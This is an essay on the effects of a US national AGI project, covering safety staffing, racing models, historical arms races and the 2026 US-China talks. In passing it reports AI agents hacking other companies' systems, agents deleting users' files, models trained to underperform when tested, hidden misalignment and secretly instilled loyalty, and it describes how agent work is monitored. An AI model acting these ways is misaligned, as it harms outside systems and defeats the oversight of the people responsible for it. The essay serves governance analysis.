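Staff counts are less reliable. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives a figure of roughly 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Anthropic claims that hundreds of its people work on safeguards, so the two counts probably cover different jobs. The 11,000 also include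 salespeople and lawyers. If half of the 11,000 do technical work, safety's share of technical staff is about 7 per cent.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, asked them how many technical staff work mainly on safety. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, which was "10+". The institute also counted papers on preventing extreme risks:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
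|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The count includes no safety papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. These counts can't be used to calculate safety's share of research, because companies keep most of their capability work secret. But they show that safety papers have not kept pace with the companies' growth. OpenAI published fewer safety papers in 2025 than in 2024, although it had several times as much compute.

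A reasonable guess from this evidence is that the leading American companies devote 5 to 10 per cent of their research effort to safety. Anthropic came first in the institute's index, so its competitors may well be near the bottom of that range or below it.

OpenAI once promised much more. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Team members later told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down their requests for compute. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, complained that products were getting the resources. By that August nearly half of the staff who worked on AGI safety had left, according to a former researcher interviewed for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Even if OpenAI had kept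 the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's total compute grew. If that total has tripled every year since mid-2023, a fifth of what OpenAI had then was about 0.7 per cent of what it had three years later.

OpenAI has kept reorganising its safety staff. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026) reports that the company set up a smaller group called Mission Alignment in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. After the head of safety systems left in July, the safety teams moved under a vice president for research and safety. OpenAI's chief research officer said this would bring safety into decisions about models earlier. He may be right, but the move also makes alignment's share of effort harder to measure, just as safety's share was hard to measure when the same engineers designed nuclear weapons and their safety switches.

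Companies have also weakened their promises to pause development. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not provide the safeguards its models need. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar pledges, and that some companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. When Anthropic filed to go public in October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the filing to mean that the company would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

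Companies do still pause training when something goes wrong. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems, and it also put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not charge customers for the extra monitoring. At that overhead, monitoring half of a company's research would use an extra 10 per cent of its research compute, more than Anthropic's whole share for safety research. Anthropic said in August that it had no need to slow down, but by early September it had paused some training as well, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). So companies will give up training time and compute for safety when a failure is visible and threatens their own systems, but research on dangers that have not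 appeared yet is much easier to postpone.

### Why the share might rise

A government project would not have to keep winning customers. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open positions in about a year, and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. People in the industry told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between labs, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose. But its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) doesn't specify how much weight each gets, so managers are legally free to spend a little or a lot on safety.

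The state can also order all American developers to slow down at once. Each company doesn't pause because its competitors would carry on, and such an order would remove the domestic part of that problem.

The state could instead leave the pace alone and reassign compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator can take extra safety compute from capability research or customers, within limits on how much service customers lose and how late any capability arrives. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but prolongs the period of danger at each capability level. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new capabilities.

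In the model's main case, moving compute from customers to safety research, most of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14. The best rule that Gan tested, which also cuts capability research, does less than one percentage point better. These percentages depend on guesses about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. The result still matters for national security control because a regulator can use this method on companies that sell their models, while a secret project with no customers would have to take every extra chip for safety from its own capability research. Its safety team would then compete directly with the project's mission.

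A regulator would have trouble checking a minimum share, because companies could relabel ordinary research as safety work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose counting anything that helps capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety, and having outside auditors check the companies' logs. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent, which is about as large as the share Anthropic reported. Officials who ran a project could inspect all of its work, but they would have less reason to embarrass it.

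Public money could pay for research that no customer buys, such as long studies of how a model's aims form during training. Harris and Harris want the government to fund this research in their national project. Lighter controls can also make safety profitable. The June order that took Fable 5 off the market showed every AI company that a weak safeguard can cost it weeks of sales.

Finally, armed forces have an even stronger need than companies for models that follow instructions. This should give them a reason to fix failures that appear in exercises, such as misread orders. It helps less with a model that behaves well in every exercise but pursues other goals later, because officers who have only seen it behave well have little reason to pay for more research.

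### Why the share might fall

In a February 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost the contract as a result. The dispute gives some indication of what the Pentagon would want from its own AI project.

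Pentagon officials said they didn't want to use AI for either purpose, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. That is a serious argument, since voters can't remove a company's managers, and a commander can't stop in the middle of an attack to negotiate with one. According to Fortune (2026), a deeper problem is that so few company leaders and officials decide how such powerful systems are built and used.

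The dispute is weaker evidence about alignment than it first appears, because usage limits govern which tasks a model may do and are separate from alignment. A military that wants fewer refusals might spend more on making models obey. But safety work also includes safeguards against misuse, and the Pentagon wanted fewer of those on its own use. The Commerce Department, by contrast, withdrew Fable 5 because outsiders might misuse it. These actions suggest that a state would fund safeguards against misuse by other people but resist those that constrain its own officials, much as military commanders resisted the locks on nuclear weapons.

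Military work would also compete with alignment research for people and chips. If a national project had to produce cyber weapons, intelligence tools and a better model by the same date, managers would probably protect the work the customer had ordered. Alignment research would lose the most if nobody could name a delivery that depended on it.

Spending on secrecy could absorb money meant for safety, because officials often put both under one heading. Suppose Congress gave a project's "safety and security" division 15 per cent of the project's budget, and guards, vetting and protected hardware used 12 per cent of the budget. The project would appear to spend more on safety than Anthropic does, but only 3 per cent would go to safety work. Some tools serve both purposes. For example, software that catches an AI agent stealing a model's weights protects the weights and also shows that the agent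 is dangerous.

Clearance rules would also reduce the number of people who could work on alignment. Universities and non-profits do a lot of alignment research, often with foreign researchers, and companies support it. The Future of Life Institute lists mentoring programmes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a Google DeepMind fund that gives outside researchers $5 million to $15 million a year. A classified project could not easily let any of these people study its newest model. The share of the project's own effort spent on safety might not change, but the country would do less safety work on that model in total.

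### Who would check the work?

Secrecy could also make safety work less reliable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a forecasting group, argues this in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it. He expects them to hide AGI for longer because they would fear public anger, competitors and being shut down. Meanwhile, they would use it to automate their research and build something stronger.

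In his scenario, only a few dozen people would be responsible for determining whether the newest system is aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The president would lack the technical knowledge to judge the answers and would hesitate to invite outside experts, because any of them might leak.

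Kokotajlo distinguishes alignment failures that a system tries to hide from those it doesn't. Developers can find and fix the unhidden failures as they would other software bugs. But a single hidden failure could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its developers and has broad access to their computers. He thinks a small, hurried group would probably miss such a failure, partly because its members would want to believe they had not taken a terrible risk.

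He used to favour secrecy because he thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind when he concluded that they were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expects China's government to find out about even a secret American AGI project, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

He would still keep the weights secret. But he wants companies to publish their best internal test scores and a written case for why each system is safe, and to let employees criticise that case in public. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to the models companies use internally. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for misalignment.

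The upper end of that estimate is doubtful, since most of those researchers would have little experience with such models and companies would struggle to monitor them all. The atmosphere calculation also shows that a few insiders can get a vital question right, but those physicists could calculate the answer from measured properties of nitrogen, and no similar calculation exists for a model's aims.

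His argument also applies to private companies, where outside checks are already limited. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests came after it had deployed its model widely among its own staff. Classification would weaken outside checks further, because an employee who shared a safety concern with an outsider could go to prison. Government testing before release might strengthen them slightly, because the testers don't work for the company.

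### Seven safety features for a national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose seven features meant to reduce the risks of a single project under direct government control. It takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project. It recommends that the project keep assessing how hard alignment is, and be ready to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if it can't do so safely. The seven features would give warnings a way to reach people with the power to act on them.

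| Feature | Could a company adopt it? | What the state could add |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reports of dangerous abilities, and protected ways to disagree | Yes, and some have parts of it | Legal protection for whistleblowers and an urgent line to the president |
| Risk thresholds and checkpoints that halt development | Yes, but competitors might continue | A halt for every American developer |
| A board of technical experts that can block new training | Yes | Legal authority from Congress |
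| Internal auditors, and a risk team separate from the managers | Yes | Inspectors whom the company can't dismiss |
| A division to track rivals and prepare for crises | Only some of the planning | Intelligence and diplomacy |
| Technology to check compliance with international limits | Partly, with chip makers | An agreement to check |
| Limits on automated research, and a plan to use it for safety | Yes | The same limits for everyone |

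A company could therefore adopt five of the seven features without the state taking it over. The effect of the first feature depends heavily on its details. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list, and whenever "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows by a set factor. When the paper appeared, OpenAI's rule required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, OpenAI's rule would require three or four rounds of tests a year, and the other two would require one or two.

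For emergencies, a project could fairly easily copy CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took from nine and a half hours to less than one. Getting a leader to act on a warning is harder, as the engineers who warned NASA about *Challenger* found.

That is why the board may be the most important of the seven. Company boards and safety committees often have less power than they seem to. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override their safety advisers. At Anthropic, an independent trust can choose most of the directors, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Managers would find it harder to ignore a board created by Congress, if Congress gave it a veto and the president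 did not fill it with supporters of the AI race.

### Can a state pay for safety without owning the laboratories?

Since 2023, Britain has given alignment a larger share of its effort than companies do. That year it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, with initial funding of £100 million. The institute tests companies' models and does its own research, but it doesn't build frontier AI. It also created the Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the fund in February 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

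In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. This fits the worry that governments come to care more about security. But Britain launched the Alignment Project a few months later, so its work on alignment continued.

Grants of this size barely change the share of effort that goes to alignment. If half of the $40 billion a year that Anthropic spends on compute is for research, each percentage point of that research compute costs $200 million a year, nearly 27 times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. Public grants are more useful for paying people who can publish their results and criticise companies freely. To raise the share, a government would have to spend billions, charge the companies a fee or require them to devote a minimum share to alignment.

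All of those are possible without a merger. Testing and approval would probably raise the share of effort that goes to safety by a few percentage points, because companies would want to pass. Security rules alone would probably leave that share unchanged or lower it slightly. The effect of a single national project is much harder to predict. It might give safety 20 per cent of its effort if it had a protected budget and a strong board. Without them, 3 per cent is plausible, and the best guess is near today's level. No American proposal so far guarantees the protected budget.

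### Why safety may be harder to automate

Even a constant share of effort on safety might stop being enough as AI does more of the research. According to IT之家, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, safety work will fall behind in a project that keeps the same share.

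Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think this could happen because safety is harder to measure. An agent trying to make a model better at programming can run the new version on a set of problems and count the correct answers, but an agent trying to make a model more honest has to judge whether the model has become more honest or just better at hiding its lies.

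Trying more ideas doesn't solve this. Suppose agents test 1,000 methods for making a model honest, and ten of them work. If the test passes all ten but also passes 5 per cent of the others, about 60 methods pass and only one in six of those works. If the test wrongly passes only one method in 1,000, about 11 pass and ten of them work. Running ten times as many agents with the first test produces about 600 methods that pass, most of them useless, and people have to sort them out.

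This kind of work is already short of people. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look, and only the 50 or so most urgent reach a person.

AI agents could greatly change the balance between capability and safety research. Suppose agents do their part of the work ten times as fast as people would, but people still have to do a tenth of capability research and a third of safety research. Capability research then becomes 5.3 times as fast and safety research 2.5 times as fast. A company that gave safety 6 per cent of its effort would have to raise that to about 12 per cent to keep the same balance of results.

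There are reasons to be less pessimistic. Agents should also speed up the safety tasks that have clear tests, such as blocking known kinds of misuse. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave far more detailed records than people do, which makes their work easier to inspect. When Anthropic counted only research done by AI, safety's share of compute was about 12 per cent, twice the overall figure, so safety research there is being automated too. But that share doesn't measure how much the research achieved.

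Chan and colleagues want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety staff with how much it speeds up other staff. A government could require this now, and could pay for more people to check the agents' results. In a classified project, each of those people would need a clearance, so the number of cleared reviewers could limit safety research more than the budget does.

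## Would one national project race less than several companies?

How careful a developer is depends partly on how close its rivals are. A company with a year's lead can spend two months on a safety test and still be ahead, while a company with a three-week lead may skip the test. Merging the American companies would end their race with one another, but China would still be competing, and its government might respond to the merger by racing harder.

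### How rivalry makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this trade-off with a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

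A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team has to cut its own level to just under *s* − Δ to overtake, and its chance of success is then roughly *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worth the risk if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

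When enmity is 0.5, a leader with a small lead of 0.05 has a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. A large lead of 0.4 raises the safety level to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent even with the large lead.

The model also covers teams that know less. The table applies the model's formulas to *n* teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ = 2.

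| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Disaster, 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More enmity between teams raises the danger, and so does adding more teams in most cases. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to drop precautions.

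Merging three American companies that compete with one Chinese developer would reduce four teams to two. If everyone's capability is known and enmity stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 39 to 23 per cent. But if the merger turns a commercial contest into one between hostile governments, and enmity rises to 1, the chance is 42 per cent, slightly higher than with four teams.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out theft, sabotage and treaties and assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, although some safety work makes a product better. Finally, it treats a merged project as no more capable than a single company, but pooled compute might put the project six to ten months further ahead.

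### Would ending commercial rivalry help much?

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined a merger in more detail in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). In it, Rose Hadshar and co-authors agree that a merger would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps only a little. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them.

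Competition can also improve safety, an effect known as a race to the top. Companies look for flaws in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. Merging the companies into one national project would remove these incentives too.

Competition between companies probably improves safety most when problems are visible. Customers notice when an AI agent deletes their files, but they can't see whether a model has hidden aims. Competition also hasn't stopped companies from weakening their promises to pause. Removing commercial rivalry would therefore probably help somewhat with the dangers that matter most to alignment researchers.

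### Who would control a single project?

Forethought's best guess is still that a merger would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. No rival company would have the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. The project would have little reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the White House than any of several companies could, since those companies would have to share access to one president.

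At the extreme, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. Its members might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, and few outsiders could detect this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give whoever controls it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. The paper argues that such a system should put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal commands.

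Congress could limit the danger by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by banning the project from political lobbying. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because the project could ignore them once it became very powerful. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are less sure that keeping several companies would help. They expect great economic inequality even with many developers, and point out that someone trying to seize power could still use extortion.

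Forethought's judgement also depends on its researchers' view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks it is 50 per cent could reasonably accept more concentrated power to reduce that risk slightly. Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear, and thinks how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several. One of its suggestions is to keep the companies separate but require a central body to approve any much larger training run.

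### How might China respond?

A merger could reduce racing with China if it gave the United States a long enough lead to slow down later. But Forethought expects a merger to prompt China to speed up as well, perhaps by merging its own developers, and China might do that faster and more efficiently.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and gains eight months by pooling compute. Its lead grows to 14 months. If China then pools its compute and also gains eight months, the lead returns to six months, but both countries reach every capability eight months sooner. Safety researchers on both sides then have eight fewer months to work. China might gain less than eight months because it has fewer advanced chips.

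China could also try to catch up by theft. A single project would be easier to guard than several companies, but spies would have more reason to attack it and might start earlier. They could also target any of its many employees and buildings. Forethought is therefore unsure whether a merger would make theft more or less likely. China could also try to slow the United States, for example by blockading Taiwan.

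American politics might prevent the project from using any remaining lead to pause, because a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would find a pause hard to justify. For all these reasons, Forethought concludes that the effect on racing between the two countries is unclear, though its best guess is that racing would intensify.

### Would a national race defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the assumptions behind a race are also reasons not to race. People who want to race assume that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival. It could erase the American lead by stealing the results, and if it couldn't steal them, it might attack before the project was finished.

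The same assumptions make losing control of AI more likely. For one country to gain a decisive advantage before others catch up, AI would have to improve extremely fast, which leaves very little time to test each system or develop new ways of controlling it. An escaped system would also be stronger than any army.

Katzke and Futerman think both countries would therefore do better to hold back. They give each country a score of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these scores, a country should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

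That threshold depends heavily on what a country expects to gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would need at least even odds that its rival was holding back before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be the better choice. Aschenbrenner, who thinks an American lead would protect democracy and leave time for safety, would presumably score it highly. Katzke and Futerman score it low because the winner still has to avoid war, loss of control and dictatorship at home.

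The prospect of a larger disaster doesn't necessarily make rivals more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who are already racing and would both be hurt by a disaster, whichever one caused it. Each player suffers the same harm from a disaster whether it deploys first or second, so that harm doesn't affect its decision about when to deploy. A RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon is more hopeful, but its players choose before the race begins. Both can settle on restraint if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the benefit of being first.

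Tan also assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing, and predicts that smaller disasters won't slow anyone down. That prediction doesn't fit 2026 very well, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their agents hacked other systems. But the pauses were short, and neither company gave up the race.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any country that openly bids for AI dominance. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If the threat is credible, both countries would develop new capabilities more slowly, leaving more years for safety work.

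Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that countries can't observe one another's progress as reliably as this plan requires. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. They expect countries to threaten sabotage anyway, so they want countries to agree on measures that make those threats less likely to end in war.

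A national project might make such a standoff more dangerous. Barnett and Scher note that the standoff works only if security is strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. A national project would aim for security that even the best spies couldn't defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that once covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, rivals can threaten only missile strikes.

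It is hard to say how likely a preventive attack would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that one would happen. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and few would risk war with a nuclear power over computers that look harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A crisis over Taiwan would add to the danger.

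The argument that racing is self-defeating applies mainly to a project that seeks military dominance. It applies much less to testing rules or staff vetting, which don't threaten China's survival.

### Races against rivals who were behind

The United States has raced before against rivals who were far behind. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had been the first to split uranium. But in June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a large programme, because it would take three or four years and the war effort needed the materials and workers. Roosevelt gave final approval for the American bomb six months later. Without the fear of a German bomb, the United States might have built its own up to a decade later than it did, though nobody can test that.

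In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a panel advising President Eisenhower warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Air Force and CIA analysts expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, believed these estimates and worked 70-hour weeks because of them. In 1961 he learned that the Soviets had four missiles that could reach the United States, while the Americans had about 40. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

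Secrecy helped both mistakes last. Germany hid its decision, and the Soviet Union hid how few missiles it had. The US missile estimates were highly classified, so only people with clearance could check them, and most worked in institutions that shared the same fear. The correction was also kept from the public until October 1961.

These cases limit how far the racing model supports secrecy. In the model, uninformed teams are safe because they know the true range of capabilities and don't imagine a rival just behind them. Real leaders who lack information tend to guess, and frightened ones may overestimate their rivals.

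Openness doesn't always correct such mistakes. President Nixon publicly ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders didn't believe him and built the largest such programme in history. Leaders can also underestimate a rival. American officials expected the Soviets to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took them four.

Today, anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models, so estimates of China's progress are probably much better than the missile estimates were. If both countries classified their best models, they would have to rely more on spies and guesswork. Barnett and Scher warn that even direct tests can mislead, because a developer may train a model to perform badly when outsiders test it.

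People disagree about whether China is now racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of it in what Chinese leaders say and do in public. They also note that the United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in such a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. Chinese companies do compete hard with American ones, but that isn't the same as a state project to gain a decisive advantage. An American national project could easily provoke China into racing.

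### Is one project easier to stop?

Barnett and Scher see one possible advantage in a merger, which is that the government would have fewer developers to coordinate if it decided to halt frontier AI. A project that found its own plans too dangerous could also assign its staff to build technology to enforce a worldwide halt. Both researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such a halt, but they still consider a national project unacceptably dangerous. They rate its risk of war as high, compared with medium if private companies stay in charge under light regulation.

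Stopping one project is simple only if its leaders want to stop. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, but almost nobody else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Army tested the bomb in July. The project no longer had a competitor, but it had a large staff and a nearly finished weapon that could be used in the war with Japan.

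NASA did pause crewed Apollo flights after the 1967 fire, but the fire was a visible disaster, whereas the news about Germany only removed the original reason for the bomb. An AI project would probably also pause after a serious accident. A warning from its own safety team would be much easier to ignore, especially if stopping meant officials had to give up the power the project gave them.

The government could also halt separate companies by law, so a pause doesn't require a merger. Merging them would mainly save time in an emergency, when inspectors might otherwise have to check several companies at once. A single project would probably be easier to halt than several companies if it had an independent board that could stop training. Without such a board, it could be harder to halt, because the official deciding whether to stop would also be responsible for winning the race.

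### What did the 2026 talks change?

Talks between the United States and China in 2026 are a small test of whether the two countries can restrain themselves. When Xi Jinping visited the White House on September 24, he called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted new limits, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). Two days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would hold regular talks on superintelligence, starting by November. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

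Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi again asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They agreed on "minimum guardrails", BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported, but the United States had tightened its chip export limits just before the meeting. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

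None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI or includes inspections. Xi's calls for safety are weak evidence that China would hold back, because a country that is behind benefits from slowing the leader whether or not it cares about safety. The incident channel may be more useful. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an act of war.

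Going further would require each country to check what the other is building. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see, and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The second claim looks doubtful in 2026, since American companies use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train their next models. A single project with its own sites would be easier to tell apart from civilian AI, and inspectors would have fewer organisations to visit. But inspectors would also learn where the chips are and how the project protects them, which is what a government worried about sabotage would most want to hide.

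## What forecast follows when these effects are combined?

Pooling compute would make a capability arrive sooner, while vetting, relocating and compartmentalizing staff would delay it. A simple formula can combine these effects. Its inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a national AI project, but the formula shows which guesses affect the forecast most.

### How a takeover changes the wait

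The formula uses four numbers:

- *R* is the number of years until the capability arrives without government control.
- *h* is the head start from pooled compute, in years of progress.
- *d* is the time lost during the transition. A project that works at half speed for its first year loses six months.
- *m* is the pace multiplier after the transition.

After the transition, the project still has *R* − *h* years of progress to make, and it makes that progress at *m* times the old pace. The new wait is therefore *d* + (*R* − *h*)/*m*. The capability arrives on its original date if *m* = (*R* − *h*)/(*R* − *d*), and sooner if *m* is higher.

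The table assumes a six-month transition delay. It compares a 12-month head start, roughly what Berg and Ho expected from consolidation, with an eight-month one, the midpoint of the later estimate for pooling five American laboratories.

| Years left without control | Break-even pace, 12-month head start | Result at a pace of 0.85 | Break-even pace, 8-month head start | Result at a pace of 0.85 |
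|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 5 months sooner | 0.83 | About the same |
| 3 | 0.80 | 2 months sooner | 0.93 | 3 months later |
| 6 | 0.91 | 5 months later | 0.97 | 9 months later |

The same takeover can speed up a short timeline and slow down a long one, because the head start comes once while a lower pace adds delay every year. At a pace of 0.85 with a 12-month head start, a takeover brings forward any capability less than about 3.8 years away and delays anything further off. With an eight-month head start, the threshold is 1.6 years. If the head start is shorter than the transition delay, the project has to work faster than the companies to finish when they would have.

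The formula is unreliable when *h* is close to *R*. If both are one year, it predicts that the capability will arrive as soon as the six-month transition ends, however slowly the project works. But researchers would still have to train the model and fix any problems.

It also fails if the pooled chips come into use too late. With 18 months left, a 12-month head start and a pace of 0.85, the formula predicts a wait of 13 months. But if engineers need 18 months to make the chips work together, the takeover saves no time. If they need 30 months, the project finishes without the pooled chips after 27 months, nine months later than if there had been no takeover.

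### The four degrees of control compared

The next table applies the formula to a capability three years away. Each range has a middle value in brackets.

| Degree of control | Head start, months | Transition delay, months | Pace multiplier | Change in arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing or approval before release | 0 | 0 to 1 (0) | 0.97 to 1.00 (0.99) | Under a month later (0 to 2 later) |
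| Security rules and staff vetting | 0 | 0 to 3 (1) | 0.80 to 0.98 (0.93) | 4 months later (1 to 12 later) |
| State-led consortium | 3 to 8 (6) | 2 to 8 (4) | 0.85 to 1.00 (0.93) | About the same (6 sooner to 11 later) |
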